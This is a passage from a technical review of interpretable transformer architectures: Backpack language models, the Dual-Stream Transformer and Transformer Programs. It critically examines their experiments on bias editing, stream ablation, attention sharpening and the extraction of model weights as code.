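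The gender experiment comes closest to the original aim. The researchers read the lists and noticed that sense 10 of many profession nouns encodes a stereotype. For "nurse", it raises the score of "She" and lowers that of "himself". They measured bias on prompts such as "My CEO said that" by dividing the probability of the more likely pronoun ("he" or "she") by that of the other, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. Setting sense 10 of the profession noun to zero reduced the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and tuning the amount removed for each profession reduced it to 2.16. A similar edit to the transformer's word embeddings only reduced its ratio from 7.02 to 6.72. The researchers had read a vector and correctly predicted what removing it would do. But much of the bias remained, so it can't all come from sense 10 of one word, and the prompts were simple, with only one profession in each.

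The source of the bias was harder to find in Sun and Hewitt's Chinese model, which uses single characters as tokens, although most Chinese words have more than one. The word for "soldier" contains the character for "arms", and removing that character's sense 15 cut the word's ratio from 58 to 21. Reducing sense 3 helped with "police" but not with other professions, and Sun and Hewitt suspect that some gender information is spread over several senses. Their Backpack also predicted slightly less well than its comparison transformer (perplexity 9.18 against 8.87), despite having more parameters (134 million against 104 million). Training was less stable because nothing rescales the weighted sum.

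In the Chinese model, each character's share of a word's weight on a given sense usually stayed within 20% of its average across contexts, so it is reasonable to treat a word as a fairly constant mixture of its characters. A minority of words were unstable for reasons Sun and Hewitt could not explain.

Picking senses by hand is impractical for thousands of corrections. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) automates the choice for the 170-million-parameter Backpack. Given one sentence, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", the method finds about ten sense vectors, out of some 800,000, that get more weight in that sentence than in general text. It then trains only those vectors and freezes the weight network. Because the scores are linear in the senses, training on such a fact moves each chosen vector towards the embeddings of the words it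 should predict.

The researchers tested the edits on longer, more natural passages and limited how much the model's loss on general text could rise. With the limit at one part in 100,000, the edits raised success rates by an average of 4.8 percentage points over six tasks, compared with 0.3 for training all the parameters. Under looser limits, the edits sometimes affected cases they should not have. The researchers also applied the corrections to GPT-J by adding the change in the Backpack's scores to GPT-J's own. Under the strictest limit, this raised success rates by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for editing GPT-J directly. Under the looser limits, it did no better than direct editing.

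### Attempts at larger models

*Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (Cruz, Adelani and Aji, 2026) describes what appear to be the largest published Backpacks, trained in English and then adapted to Indonesian and Swahili. Their weight networks are the size of GPT-2 medium and large, with 345 million and 762 million parameters. The larger Backpacks did better on every test. But the scaling experiment compares Backpacks only with one another, so it doesn't show whether the shrinking lead over ordinary transformers reported in 2023 becomes a deficit. No one seems to have trained a Backpack with billions of parameters.

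Converting an existing model into a Backpack would take less compute than training one from scratch. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, tried this with SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, but the converted model was much worse at predicting text. Its perplexity rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357, depending on the training method. Even when they froze the original network and trained only the new sense modules, perplexity reached 237.

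Cruz and Aji's explanation is that the model's final vectors vary in too many directions. The 32 most important directions, one for each sense, cover 84.9% of the variance, and covering 95% takes 287. They say this is not a proof of impossibility. The explanation is probably also incomplete, because a Backpack adds up the senses of every token in the context, so it has far more than 32 vectors to combine.

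They then left the original model unchanged and added the weighted sum to its final vector. The new output is $B + gM$, where $B$ is the model's own final vector, $M$ is the sum of senses, and $g$ is a single learned number that starts at zero. Perplexity stayed at 25.1 and the senses could distinguish different uses of a word, but the added path contributed only 1.7% by their measure. In a version with 1.7 billion parameters, it contributed 1.5%, and the senses agreed less well with human similarity ratings. The exact split still holds for $gM$, but almost all of the prediction now comes from $B$, which is as hard to interpret as before.

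### Readable shares, unreadable weights

In the table for "river bank", "river" contributes −1.5 to the score for "loan", but deleting "river" raises that score by 5.5. The weights for each sense must add up to one across tokens, so when "bank" is the only token left, both of its senses get a weight of 1. The score for "loan" becomes 4 + 2 = 6, the score for "flooded" drops to 2, and the model now predicts "loan" with 98% probability. Most of the effect of "river" on "loan" came from reducing the weights on "bank", which the table doesn't count in the contribution of "river".

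The shares are an exact record of what the model added up. They don't explain why it added those things in those amounts, because that happens in the weight network, which is an ordinary transformer with nearly three quarters of the parameters. (Whether attention weights explain a prediction is a dispute that applies to ordinary transformers too.)

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) made the general version of this objection in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, years before Backpacks existed. A linear model is easy to interpret because its coefficients are fixed. If a deep network can compute new coefficients for every input, they wrote, the result is "surely no more interpretable than" any other deep network. To address this, they added a training penalty that makes the coefficients change slowly between similar inputs, so that the model behaves like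 a linear one near each input. Backpacks have no such penalty, and changing one word can change all the weights.

Hewitt and colleagues noted in 2023 that if there are at least as many linearly independent sense vectors as the vectors have dimensions, a sufficiently complex weight network could treat them as "an arbitrary basis", a set of building blocks that can be combined into any output. Their largest model has 768 dimensions and 16 senses per token, so about fifty different tokens could supply enough vectors. The network could then compute a prediction internally and produce weights that reproduce it. The words' shares of the prediction would still add up exactly, but they might go to words that had nothing to do with how the network computed it. Non-negative weights make this harder because they limit which outputs the vectors can form. For example, no such mixture of (1, 0) and (0,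 1) has a negative coordinate. Adding vectors that point in other directions removes much of this limit.

They made the remark while answering a different question, whether Backpacks are as expressive as transformers. They said they don't know. Gao and colleagues suspect that adding up fixed senses is too limited when the senses of different words interact nonlinearly. The more freely the weight network can combine sense vectors to get around that limit, the less reason there is to take each share literally.

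The experiments suggest that trained Backpacks fall in between. Sense 10 of "nurse" holds pronouns, and removing it has the expected effect, which there would be no reason to expect if the senses were arbitrary building blocks. But the predictions also depend heavily on the weights. When Cruz and colleagues kept the sense vectors of their adapted models and gave all senses equal weight, the loss rose from about 3 to 10.1, close to the 10.8 that random guessing from the whole vocabulary would give. Keeping only the top sense for each token gave about 8.8. Some of this increase is to be expected when a model runs with weights it never had in training. Still, the table of sense vectors alone would let someone predict very little of what the model would write.

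The same limit applies to the question about the animal that spins webs. To answer "8", a Backpack would have to weight the senses of "legs", "webs" and the other words in the prompt so that their sum favours "8". The shares would show which senses contributed. If the model represented "spider" as an intermediate step, it would do so in the weight network, and finding that step would take the same post-hoc tools as in any other transformer.

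Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, but they "believe no architecture is". They defend a guarantee about interventions, whose usefulness depends on how well the senses specialise for the purpose at hand. Since the weights for each sense add up to at most one over all occurrences of a word, setting the first sense of "bank" to zero can never lower the score of "loan" by more than 4, whatever the text and however the weight network works. This guarantee covers only one prediction at a time, because if the edit leads the model to write a different word, the transformer reads that word too and computes new weights.

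## The Dual-Stream Transformer, which keeps input tokens in a separate stream

A Backpack keeps its word vectors separate from the network that weights them and combines the two only at the output. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) maintains a similar separation through every layer. It divides the residual stream into a token stream, which starts as the token embeddings, and a context stream, which starts at zero. The architecture fixes which components can write to each stream.

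Two problems motivated the Dual-Stream Transformer. The first is that an ordinary residual stream is a running total, which hides what each component added. The second is that when researchers disable a head to find out what it does, other components often make up for the loss.

### The update rules

Write $x_t$ for the token stream, $x_e$ for the context stream and $x = x_t + x_e$ for their sum. In the default mode, layer $\ell$ makes two updates:

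$$x_t^{(\ell+1)} = x_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}\big(x^{(\ell)},\ x_t^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad x_e^{(\ell+1)} = x_e^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{FFN}\big(x_t^{(\ell+1)} + x_e^{(\ell)}\big).$$

The first input to attention supplies the queries and keys, and the second supplies the values. The equations leave out the rescaling before each step. Attention updates only the token stream, and the feed-forward layer updates only the context stream. Both read the sum of the two streams, and the model also predicts from this sum.

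The token stream doesn't stay tied to one token in this mode. In the earlier example, a head at "bank" added (0.5, 1.5), mostly from "river", to the embedding (2, 0). Here the token stream at "bank" becomes the same mixture, (2.5, 1.5). The default mode keeps the output of the feed-forward layers out of the token stream. A researcher who records the attention weights and rescaling factors from one run can therefore write the token stream at any layer as a sum of input embeddings, each multiplied by known matrices, plus some constants. This divides the stream exactly among the input tokens, although the number of routes from one token to another grows with every layer. The feed-forward layers can affect this sum only by changing the attention weights.

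In the stricter mode, the token stream is frozen at the embeddings, and attention writes to the context stream too:

$$x_t^{(\ell)} = x_t^{(0)}, \qquad x_e^{(\ell+1)} = x_e^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}\big(x^{(\ell)},\ x_t^{(0)}\big) + \mathrm{FFN}(\cdot).$$

The token stream at "bank" now stays at (2, 0) in every layer, and the (0.5, 1.5) goes into the context stream. The token stream is "frozen" in the sense that no layer changes it, but training still adjusts the embedding table.

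The frozen stream is token-tied by definition, but reading it reveals nothing new because each vector in it is a copy of a row in the embedding table. The stream is useful because it limits what the attention heads can move.

### What a head can carry

Let $E(x_j)$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$, and let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that a head at position $i$ gives to it. In the frozen mode, the head's output is

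$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, u(x_j), \qquad u(x) = W_O W_V\, \mathrm{norm}(E(x)).$$

The vector $u(x)$ depends only on the token, so one could compute it for the whole vocabulary and store a table for each head. A head in the last layer that reads "bank" gets the same vector in a text about rivers as in one about mortgages. In an ordinary transformer, all the earlier layers would have changed the vector before the head read it. MemoryLLM instead uses fixed tables for the feed-forward layers and leaves attention unrestricted.

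The restriction also limits how the model can reason. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a feed-forward layer could work out "spider" at the position of "webs" and write it to the context stream there. But heads move only embeddings, so no head can carry "spider" to the final word. The heads at "is" have to fetch "animal", "spins" and "webs" separately, and the feed-forward layers at that position have to combine them.

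Queries and keys provide one way around this because they read both streams, so what the model computes at "webs" can change how much attention "webs" receives. Each head can pass on only one number per source position this way, but someone who treats the heads as simple copying devices would overlook this effect.

The restriction comes from the values, and freezing the stream is not enough to impose it. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, describes a related model with a frozen token stream, but gives equations in which the values read the sum of both streams. Adding its two streams together gives

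$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}(x^{(\ell)}) + \mathrm{FFN}(\cdot),$$

which is the update rule of an ordinary transformer. Anyone can subtract the embedding from an ordinary residual stream and call the two parts by different names, without limiting what the model can do.

A companion paper, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), describes a stricter version with no learned value or output matrices. Each head copies its own 64 of an embedding's 384 numbers unchanged.

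### Four ways of mixing heads

A transformer can treat each of its vectors as a set of equal blocks, one for each head. Ordinary value and output matrices blend all the blocks. Kerce and Fox offer four levels of blending, which can be set separately for the value matrix, the output matrix and the two matrices of each feed-forward layer. The parameter counts below are for one matrix in a model with 512 dimensions and eight heads.

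| Mixing | What it does to the blocks | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Leaves them unchanged | 0 |
| Independent | Transforms each block with its own matrix | 32,768 |
| Kronecker | Adds whole blocks together, each multiplied by one number | 64 |
| Dense | Lets every number affect every other | 262,144 |

Kronecker mixing takes its name from the Kronecker product, an operation that builds a large matrix out of copies of a small one. Suppose there are two heads with two numbers each, that the blocks hold (1, 3) and (2, 0), and that the mixing matrix is

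$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new first block is 1·(1, 3) + 0.5·(2, 0) = (2, 3), and the new second block is −1·(1, 3) + 2·(2, 0) = (3, −3). The first number in a block combines only with the first number in another block. The operation needs four weights, where a dense matrix would need sixteen, and each weight shows how much of one block goes into another.

Independent mixing and Kronecker mixing, the middle two of the four schemes, can each do something the other can't. Independent mixing can turn (1, 3) into (3, 1) inside a block, and Kronecker mixing can add one block to another. Kerce and Fox present the schemes as a sequence in which each can do everything the previous one can, which is wrong for these two.

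When the token stream is frozen and both the value and output steps use Kronecker mixing, each block that an attention layer writes is a sum of embedding blocks, each multiplied by a single number. In a model with six heads, 36 numbers therefore describe everything one layer takes from one source token.

The mixing weights that Kerce and Fox's model learned were close to one in the first two layers and rose to about 3.5 in the last. Head 0 exchanged information with many of the other heads. Kerce and Fox call it a hub but didn't test this by deleting its connections. The weights also measure only how much passes between blocks. Nobody has worked out what the blocks of an embedding represent, so this part of the model is token-tied but not yet meaningful.

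In the configuration that Kerce and Fox recommend, the feed-forward layers use dense mixing, as queries and keys do in every configuration. The context stream can therefore mix all the blocks, even though attention can't.

### What the constraints cost

Kerce and Fox trained small models on schoolbook material covering mathematics, science and reading comprehension. They used a vocabulary of 4,000 tokens to compare the mixing schemes and one of 8,000 to compare the stream modes.

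The validation loss was 2.42 with dense mixing throughout, 2.48 with Kronecker mixing in attention, and 2.50 with independent mixing in attention. It reached 2.62 when the feed-forward layers also used independent mixing, so isolating the blocks there increased the loss more than isolating them in attention. The paper reports the increases over the dense model as 2.5%, 3.3% and 7.9%. In perplexity, the increases are about 6% for Kronecker mixing and 22% for the fully independent model.

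The 2.5% understates how much the recommended design raises loss, because the dense model in this comparison already has split streams. The other experiment, which used Kronecker mixing in attention throughout, measured the effect of the split. The loss was 2.58 with a single stream, 2.67 in the default mode and 2.66 in the frozen mode. Splitting the stream therefore raised loss by about 3%, and freezing the token stream didn't raise it further.

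In the companion paper, Kerce and Fox tested both constraints together on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. An ordinary transformer had a loss of 1.81. A frozen token stream with dense mixing raised it to 1.84, independent attention to 1.91, and independent mixing everywhere to 2.10. But the ordinary model had 22.2 million parameters, and the other three had 21.2, 18.5 and 13.4 million, so part of the increase in loss may come from having fewer parameters rather than from the constraints.

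Differences of a few hundredths in loss are hard to give much weight. In a test of different head counts, a six-head model with Kronecker attention has a loss of 2.84, though it has the same vocabulary and number of training passes as the model that scored 2.48. That gap is six times the reported loss penalty for Kronecker mixing. The paper also gives the model size as 23 million parameters in one place and 29 million in another, and it lists the same four mixing results under the default mode in one table and the frozen mode in another. Kerce and Fox acknowledge that schoolbook text probably makes orderly structure easier to learn, and that the loss penalty may rise in larger models trained on ordinary web text.

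Two streams don't have to make predictions worse. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) splits the work differently, to improve performance. In an ordinary transformer, the vector at "bank" both helps predict the next word and stores information for later positions. Their model adds an extra position after each token. The original position stores information, while the extra one makes the prediction and is dropped from memory after 64 more tokens.

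This lowered the loss at every model size tested, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion, although each training step took up to twice as long. Models that had the extra step without the separation improved less. In the models with separate streams, neither stream is tied to individual tokens, since attention mixes information from different words in both. These results suggest that a second stream need not raise the loss by itself, and that the Dual-Stream Transformer's higher loss comes from limiting what attention heads can move.

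### Removing one stream

To test whether the streams have different functions, Kerce and Fox trained a model in the default mode and then ablated one whole stream, removing or replacing it when they ran the model.

| Change | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | |
| Token stream set to zero | 3.89 | 36% |
| Token stream replaced with random embeddings | 3.65 | 28% |
| Context stream set to zero | 3.12 | 9.5% |

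The Dual-Stream Transformer paper concludes that the token stream carries the essential content and the context stream refines it. In the default mode, though, the token stream holds both the current word and everything that attention has brought from other words, so removing it unsurprisingly does more damage than removing the context stream.

The paper doesn't say at which layers the researchers removed the streams, which makes the numbers hard to interpret. If they had set the token stream to zero before the first layer, the model would have had no input text. Guessing uniformly among 4,000 tokens gives a loss of 8.3, and even a model that predicted tokens by their overall frequency would probably do much worse than 3.89. The researchers probably removed the token stream late, after the feed-forward layers had copied much of its information into the context stream. In that case, each stream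 can support a fair prediction without the other, which is weak evidence that the streams have separate functions.

In Kerce and Fox's table, zeroing does more damage (36%) than random embeddings (28%). They write the reverse, and infer from it that the model depends on specific learned structure in the token stream. If the table is right, some of the damage from zeroing may simply come from giving the final layer a vector of an unusual size.

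The experiment doesn't cover the frozen mode, where the balance between the two streams has to be different. In that mode, the token stream at the last position contains only the embedding of the current word. If that word were "bank", a model without the context stream just before the output could predict only which word tends to follow "bank" in general. Everything that depends on the rest of the sentence is in the context stream, which the design leaves unconstrained.

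### The coreference heads

Kerce and Fox also looked for heads that perform coreference resolution, which here means connecting a pronoun to the word it refers to. In a model with independent attention, head 3 of layer 4 gave its highest weight to the correct word in 48.3% of cases. They report that heads in the dense model reached only 25 to 30%, and take the difference as evidence that independent attention makes heads specialise.

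The companion paper, which gives the same score for the same head, weakens this claim. The test had 29 cases from 13 short prompts, and the best head in an ordinary transformer scored 46.9%. The difference of 1.4 percentage points between the two heads is smaller than one case out of 29.

Kerce and Fox argue there that the constrained model's good heads are at least easier to find, because the top five are all in layers 3 and 4, while the ordinary transformer's are spread out. But the constrained model also had twelve heads that scored above 30%, compared with seven in the ordinary transformer. If several heads do the same job, deleting one may have little effect, which was one of the problems the design was meant to solve. Also, a high attention weight on a word doesn't show that the model uses that word.

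They also used sentences such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it" to identify heads whose attention depends on the order of the nouns. They then switched these heads off and measured whether attention from "it" still favoured the tool over the container. The effect size, which is the change divided by the spread of the scores, was −0.16 for the model with a frozen stream and independent attention and −0.30 for the ordinary transformer. They describe the damage to the constrained model as minimal.

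In the raw scores, however, the constrained model's preference for the tool was tiny to begin with, a difference of 0.0058 in attention weight, and it fell to 0.0008. The intervention therefore removed about 86% of the preference it was supposed to leave intact. The model with independent mixing everywhere had the largest effect size, −0.67, so more isolation between heads did not mean less damage.

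### Sharpening attention

If a head spreads its attention over several words, its output is a blend, and a person can't describe the head as picking out one word. Kerce and Fox tested how much their models depend on such blends. After training, they multiplied the attention scores by a factor $\alpha$ before the softmax:

$$A_\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

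This is the same as raising every attention weight to the power $\alpha$ and rescaling so that the weights add up to one. The head at "bank" that gave 0.75 to "river" and 0.25 to "bank" would give them 0.9 and 0.1 at $\alpha = 2$. At $\alpha = 16$, "river" would get about 43 million times as much weight as "bank", so the head would in effect copy a single word.

The losses below are for models with a frozen token stream.

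| Mixing in attention | α = 1 | α = 4 | α = 16 | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.16 | 20% |
| Kronecker | 1.84 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 16% |
| Independent | 1.87 | 2.12 | 2.38 | 27% |

None of the models collapsed. Kerce and Fox take this as a sign that the heads have learned discrete algorithms, which select particular words and don't need to blend them. Isolating the heads doesn't seem to be the cause, because the model with independent heads held up worst, and dense mixing held up better.

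The paper's explanation for the Kronecker result is that heads can compensate for each other's errors through the mixing weights. Nobody has tested this, and it doesn't explain why dense mixing, which allows at least as much communication, degraded more. Kronecker mixing's advantage is also small. Dense mixing has the lower loss at $\alpha = 4$, and Kronecker mixing's loss is only 0.02 lower at $\alpha = 16$.

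The losses also rose by a nontrivial amount. The dense model's increase of 0.36 means its perplexity was about 43% higher. Interpreting that number requires knowing how much the models depend on attention. A model that predicts mostly from the current word would also keep working after its attention was sharpened, and an ordinary transformer might too. A run with scrambled attention weights and one with a single-stream model would help separate these explanations, but the experiment includes neither.

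Sharpening could still be useful as a check on individual heads. If a head's effect on the output stays the same at $\alpha = 16$, it is safe to describe the head as copying the word it attends to most.

### Do the streams make a model easier to change?

Kerce's paper on per-layer supervision gives some evidence about whether other components still make up for a deleted head. Kerce trained two six-layer models with frozen token streams. One learned in the usual way, from the error in its final prediction. The other was also trained to predict the next token from the stream at every layer, which is called per-layer supervision.

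Kerce then deleted two heads that seemed to track names and other entities. In a test with only eight cases, the probability of the correct capitalisation fell by 11.4 percentage points in the model with supervision and 2.1 in the model without it. On 50 pronoun puzzles, the effect varied much more from case to case with supervision (a standard deviation of 6.3 points) than without it (0.6). Kerce highlights a 23-fold difference between the average effects, but that ratio means little because neither average is clearly different from zero.

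In these experiments, the rest of the model still compensated despite the frozen token stream. But if the published equations are accurate, the attention values in both models are computed from the combined stream, which makes the model without supervision close to an ordinary transformer. The experiments therefore don't show how much redundancy remains when heads can move only embeddings.

A separate experiment is more favourable to splitting the stream. Researchers often steer a model by adding a vector to its residual stream, for example to make "loan" more likely, but this can also make unrelated words more likely. Kerce (2026), in *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers*, measured the number of directions in which a small change to the stream has a distinct effect on the predicted words. This number affects how much steering changes unrelated words. In the middle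 layers of single-stream models, there were effectively only 8 such directions out of 516. Splitting the stream raised the number by up to 22 and helped more than per-layer supervision did. The models had the same number of parameters, so size can't explain this result, though it might explain the differences in validation loss.

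## Transformer Programs, which can be converted into code

The Dual-Stream Transformer separates two kinds of content, but within each stream every layer still adds its output to a running total. In a Transformer Program, each component instead writes its output into its own slot, and after training a script can convert the whole model into Python code.

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) builds on RASP, a small programming language from 2021 that describes what transformers can compute. The Tracr compiler could already turn a hand-written RASP program into transformer weights. Friedman and colleagues wanted a model that learns from data in the usual way but whose weights always correspond to some program.

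### Variables in separate slots

The residual stream of a Transformer Program is a list of named variables. In the simplest version, each variable has one of $k$ possible values, and the model stores it as $k$ numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. The stream starts with two variables, the token and its position. An attention head $h$ then appends its output to the stream $x$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = [\,x\,;\ h(x)\,].$$

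A model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer therefore ends with $2 + LH$ variables, plus one for each feed-forward component. In the earlier example, "bank" would keep its own slot and the information a head read from "river" would go into a separate one, so the two could not merge into (2.5, 1.5).

Each head reads three variables, one as the query, one as the key and one as the value. Its attention rule is a $k \times k$ table of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row, so every query value has one matching key value. The head copies the value variable from the nearest position with the matching key, or from the marker at the start of the text if no position matches. Because it copies one value instead of averaging several, its output is also one of $k$ values.

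A feed-forward component reads two variables at its own position and returns one new value. With $k = 8$ there are only 64 possible inputs, so the script can print them all as a lookup table. To count, some heads add up numbers from every matching position instead of copying from one.

At the end, a linear classifier assigns each variable a weight for every possible answer and adds up the contributions. These weights are the least constrained part of a Transformer Program. They are ordinary decimals, which the script saves in a file next to the code.

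### Choices that start soft

Gradient descent improves a model through many small changes, but there is no small change between reading one slot and reading another. During training, the model therefore reads a weighted mixture of the options. If option $i$ has a learned score $\phi_i$, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((\phi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\phi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where $g_i$ is random noise, which makes the model try different options, and $\tau$ is a temperature. Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over the course of training. Leaving out the noise, two options with scores of 1 and 0.5 start with weights of 0.54 and 0.46 and end with practically 1 and 0. When training is over, the script keeps only the highest-scoring option for each choice.

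This last step can change what the model does. Suppose one slot holds a count of 4 and another a count of 2. During training, a head with weights of 0.54 and 0.46 passes on about 3.1, and later components are trained to use that value, but the finished program passes on 4 instead.

### A small program, line by line

Friedman and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy task. The input alternates letters and digits and ends with a letter, and the model has to give the digit that followed the same letter earlier. For "a1b2b2a" the answer is 1. If the letter is new, the model should answer "unknown". The vocabulary has four letters and four digits. The model has two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward components, and it got every held-out example right.

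The head in layer 1 uses position as both query and key. Its rule is a list: position 2 reads position 1, position 4 reads position 3, and so on. It copies the token it finds, so each position now also stores the token before it. The head in layer 2 uses the current token as its query and these stored tokens as keys. Its code, shortened here to two of its branches, is:

```python
def predicate_2(token, attn_1_output):
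    if token in {"a"}:
        return attn_1_output == "a"
    if token in {"b"}:
        return attn_1_output == "b"

attn_2_pattern = select_closest(
    attn_1_outputs, tokens, predicate_2)
attn_2_outputs = aggregate(attn_2_pattern, tokens)
```

Here `select_closest` finds the nearest position that satisfies the rule, and `aggregate` copies the token from it. On "a1b2b2a", with the start marker at position 0, the variables are:

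| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Layer 1 reads position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Layer 1 output | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| Layer 2 output | start | start | start | start | 2 | start | 1 |

To trace the final 1 back to its source, a reader starts at position 7. The token there is "a", so the head in layer 2 attends to a position whose layer 1 output is "a". Only position 2 qualifies, because the head in layer 1 copied "a" there from position 1. The token at position 2 is 1, which becomes the answer. In a Backpack, by contrast, an ordinary transformer computes the weights, so a reader can't trace the reason for each one in the same way.

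In the printed rule for layer 1, position 9 reads position 0 instead of position 8. This is harmless because inputs have only ten positions and no later position uses what position 9 stores. But a reader has to work that out before deciding whether the line is a bug.

Each copied value comes from exactly one input position, and which position that is depends on the text as well as the architecture. Values from lookup tables can instead depend on several positions. In a program that checks whether brackets balance, a feed-forward component returns 13 when an opening bracket comes right before a closing bracket of the wrong type, and a head in the next layer searches for 13. The number represents a pair of tokens, and a reader can interpret it only by consulting the table that produced it.

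### What the early programs could do

On five of seven algorithmic tasks with inputs of 8 or 16 tokens, the best programs got more than 99% of output tokens right. They scored 98.4% on a double count (for each token, how many distinct tokens occur equally often) and 75.7% on ranking tokens by frequency. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, and the gap grew with problem size. It exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, which had 16 symbols and inputs of length 16.

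Many of the learned programs don't follow the procedure a programmer would use. In one sorting program, an attention head looks for a 1 when the output position is early and a 4 when it is late. If it finds a 4, the program becomes more likely to output 4 at positions three to six. This is a reasonable heuristic for short random lists. By combining enough of these heuristics, the program exceeded 99% accuracy in about 300 lines.

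String reversal shows that the problem lies in training, because the architecture can represent a short solution that gradient descent didn't find. A person can write a program that reverses strings of any length in three statements, which find the end, subtract the current position, and copy the token at the resulting position. The best learned program for strings of up to eight tokens had 713 lines, even after unnecessary code was removed automatically. With 16 symbols and length 16, training from a random start reached only about 24% accuracy. When Friedman and colleagues set the attention rules and chose the variables by hand, leaving the rest to training, two of three runs reached 99.9% and the third 80.8%. When they left the choice of variables for either head to training, accuracy fell to between 14 and 44%.

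The researchers also trained Transformer Programs on real text. One task was to label the people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words. The best program scored 76.1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false labels. An ordinary transformer trained on the same sentences scored 70.5, and giving each word its most common label scored 66.2. But on two of four text classification tasks, a method that ignores word order came within half a point of the program, so those results provide little evidence about what the program's attention heads contribute.

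To handle a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the programs for text describe each word by a few variables with 32 or 64 values each. Training determines which words share a value. One value covers "Australia", "France" and "Spain", and another covers "during", "leader", "quoted" and "manager". In one rule, the label for a place becomes more likely if the preceding word belongs to a group that includes "at" and "In", which makes sense. But the group also includes "Saturday" and "match", so part of the rule has no obvious meaning even though every step of it is visible.

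### Shorter programs and formulas

In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) tried to make training more reliable and the code shorter. Their method switches to weights that can reach exactly zero as the temperature falls, lets heads blend the discrete rule with a continuous score, and gives counting heads information about position. The output is still Python code. For frequency ranking, token accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.8% and the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. A program that sorts questions into six topics shrank from 5,520 lines to 827, while its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6%.

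Most of their largest gain, from 66.8% to 91.8% on the double count, comes from a weak rerun of the baseline, since the original paper had reported 98.4% with the old method. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke later implemented the same changes for frequency ranking in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) and got an average token accuracy of 65.0%, compared with 81.8% without them.

The blending also makes it harder to know what the code represents. How much a head relies on its rule depends on how uncertain the rule is, but the code that Lai-Dang and colleagues print for such heads shows only the rule. If the continuous score affected the answer, the code omits part of the computation.

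The Discrete Transformer, introduced in *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, January 2026), produces formulas instead of long lists of cases. Its residual stream holds single numbers, again in separate slots. Attention can only copy a number from one position to another. Small feed-forward networks, which take two numbers and return one, do all the arithmetic.

To extract the code, a script tests whether each head always reads from a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each small network, a search program looks for a short formula that fits its inputs and outputs. The script then works backwards from the answer, replacing each variable with its definition.

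One task asks whether exactly one of the last two bits, $x$ and $y$, is 1. The extracted code contains a product of the bits with rounded coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.56. Multiplied out, it is very nearly

$$x + y - 2xy,$$

which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal. This is easier to understand than a lookup table, and unlike the categorical programs, the Discrete Transformer can also handle decimals, as in a moving average.

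The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks. The worst failures were a simulation of magnetic motion (2% accuracy) and binary division by three (67%). In both cases the program's typical error was about the same size as the network's error in training, so the network probably never learned the task. Zhang and colleagues had excluded tasks whose rule their formula search couldn't express, which favours the method.

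These programs are fitted to the network's behavior, whereas the code of a Transformer Program is translated directly from its weights. The fitted programs can also work on fewer inputs than their formulas suggest. For example, the code for a running total adds the current number to the one nine places back. This appears to work only because every training input has ten numbers, so the next number to add is always nine places behind the latest total.

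### Where the model and its program disagree

Published accuracies for Transformer Programs usually count single output tokens, so a sum with one wrong digit gets partial credit even though the answer is wrong. It also isn't always clear whether the score is for the model in training or for the code that people read. Lee and colleagues, at the company Martian, examined both problems in October 2026.

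They distinguish the soft model, which is the network during training, when each choice is still a mixture of options; the hard model, which is the same network after each choice is reduced to one option; and the extracted program, which is the Python code. They trained 2,160 models on nine tasks, using 48 sizes per task and five random starts for each size, and counted an answer as correct only if every token was right. They then adjusted the training, mainly by adding examples of the kinds that the models got wrong, and searched the results for errors. The table gives the best model for each task.

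| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct | Whole answers after changes to training | Error found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of each value | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% | 99.79% | Yes |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% | 98.60% | Yes |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% | 96.50% | Yes |
| Double count | 98.41% | 97.45% | 100% | No |
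| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% | Yes |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% | Yes |
| Addition with position hints | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% | Yes |

The addition model that got three quarters of its tokens right gave the correct sum less than 3% of the time. The later improvement came from several changes at once, including more data and larger models, so it is unclear how much the new examples contributed. The improved program still made mistakes, such as giving 31 instead of 41 as the sum of 19 and 22.

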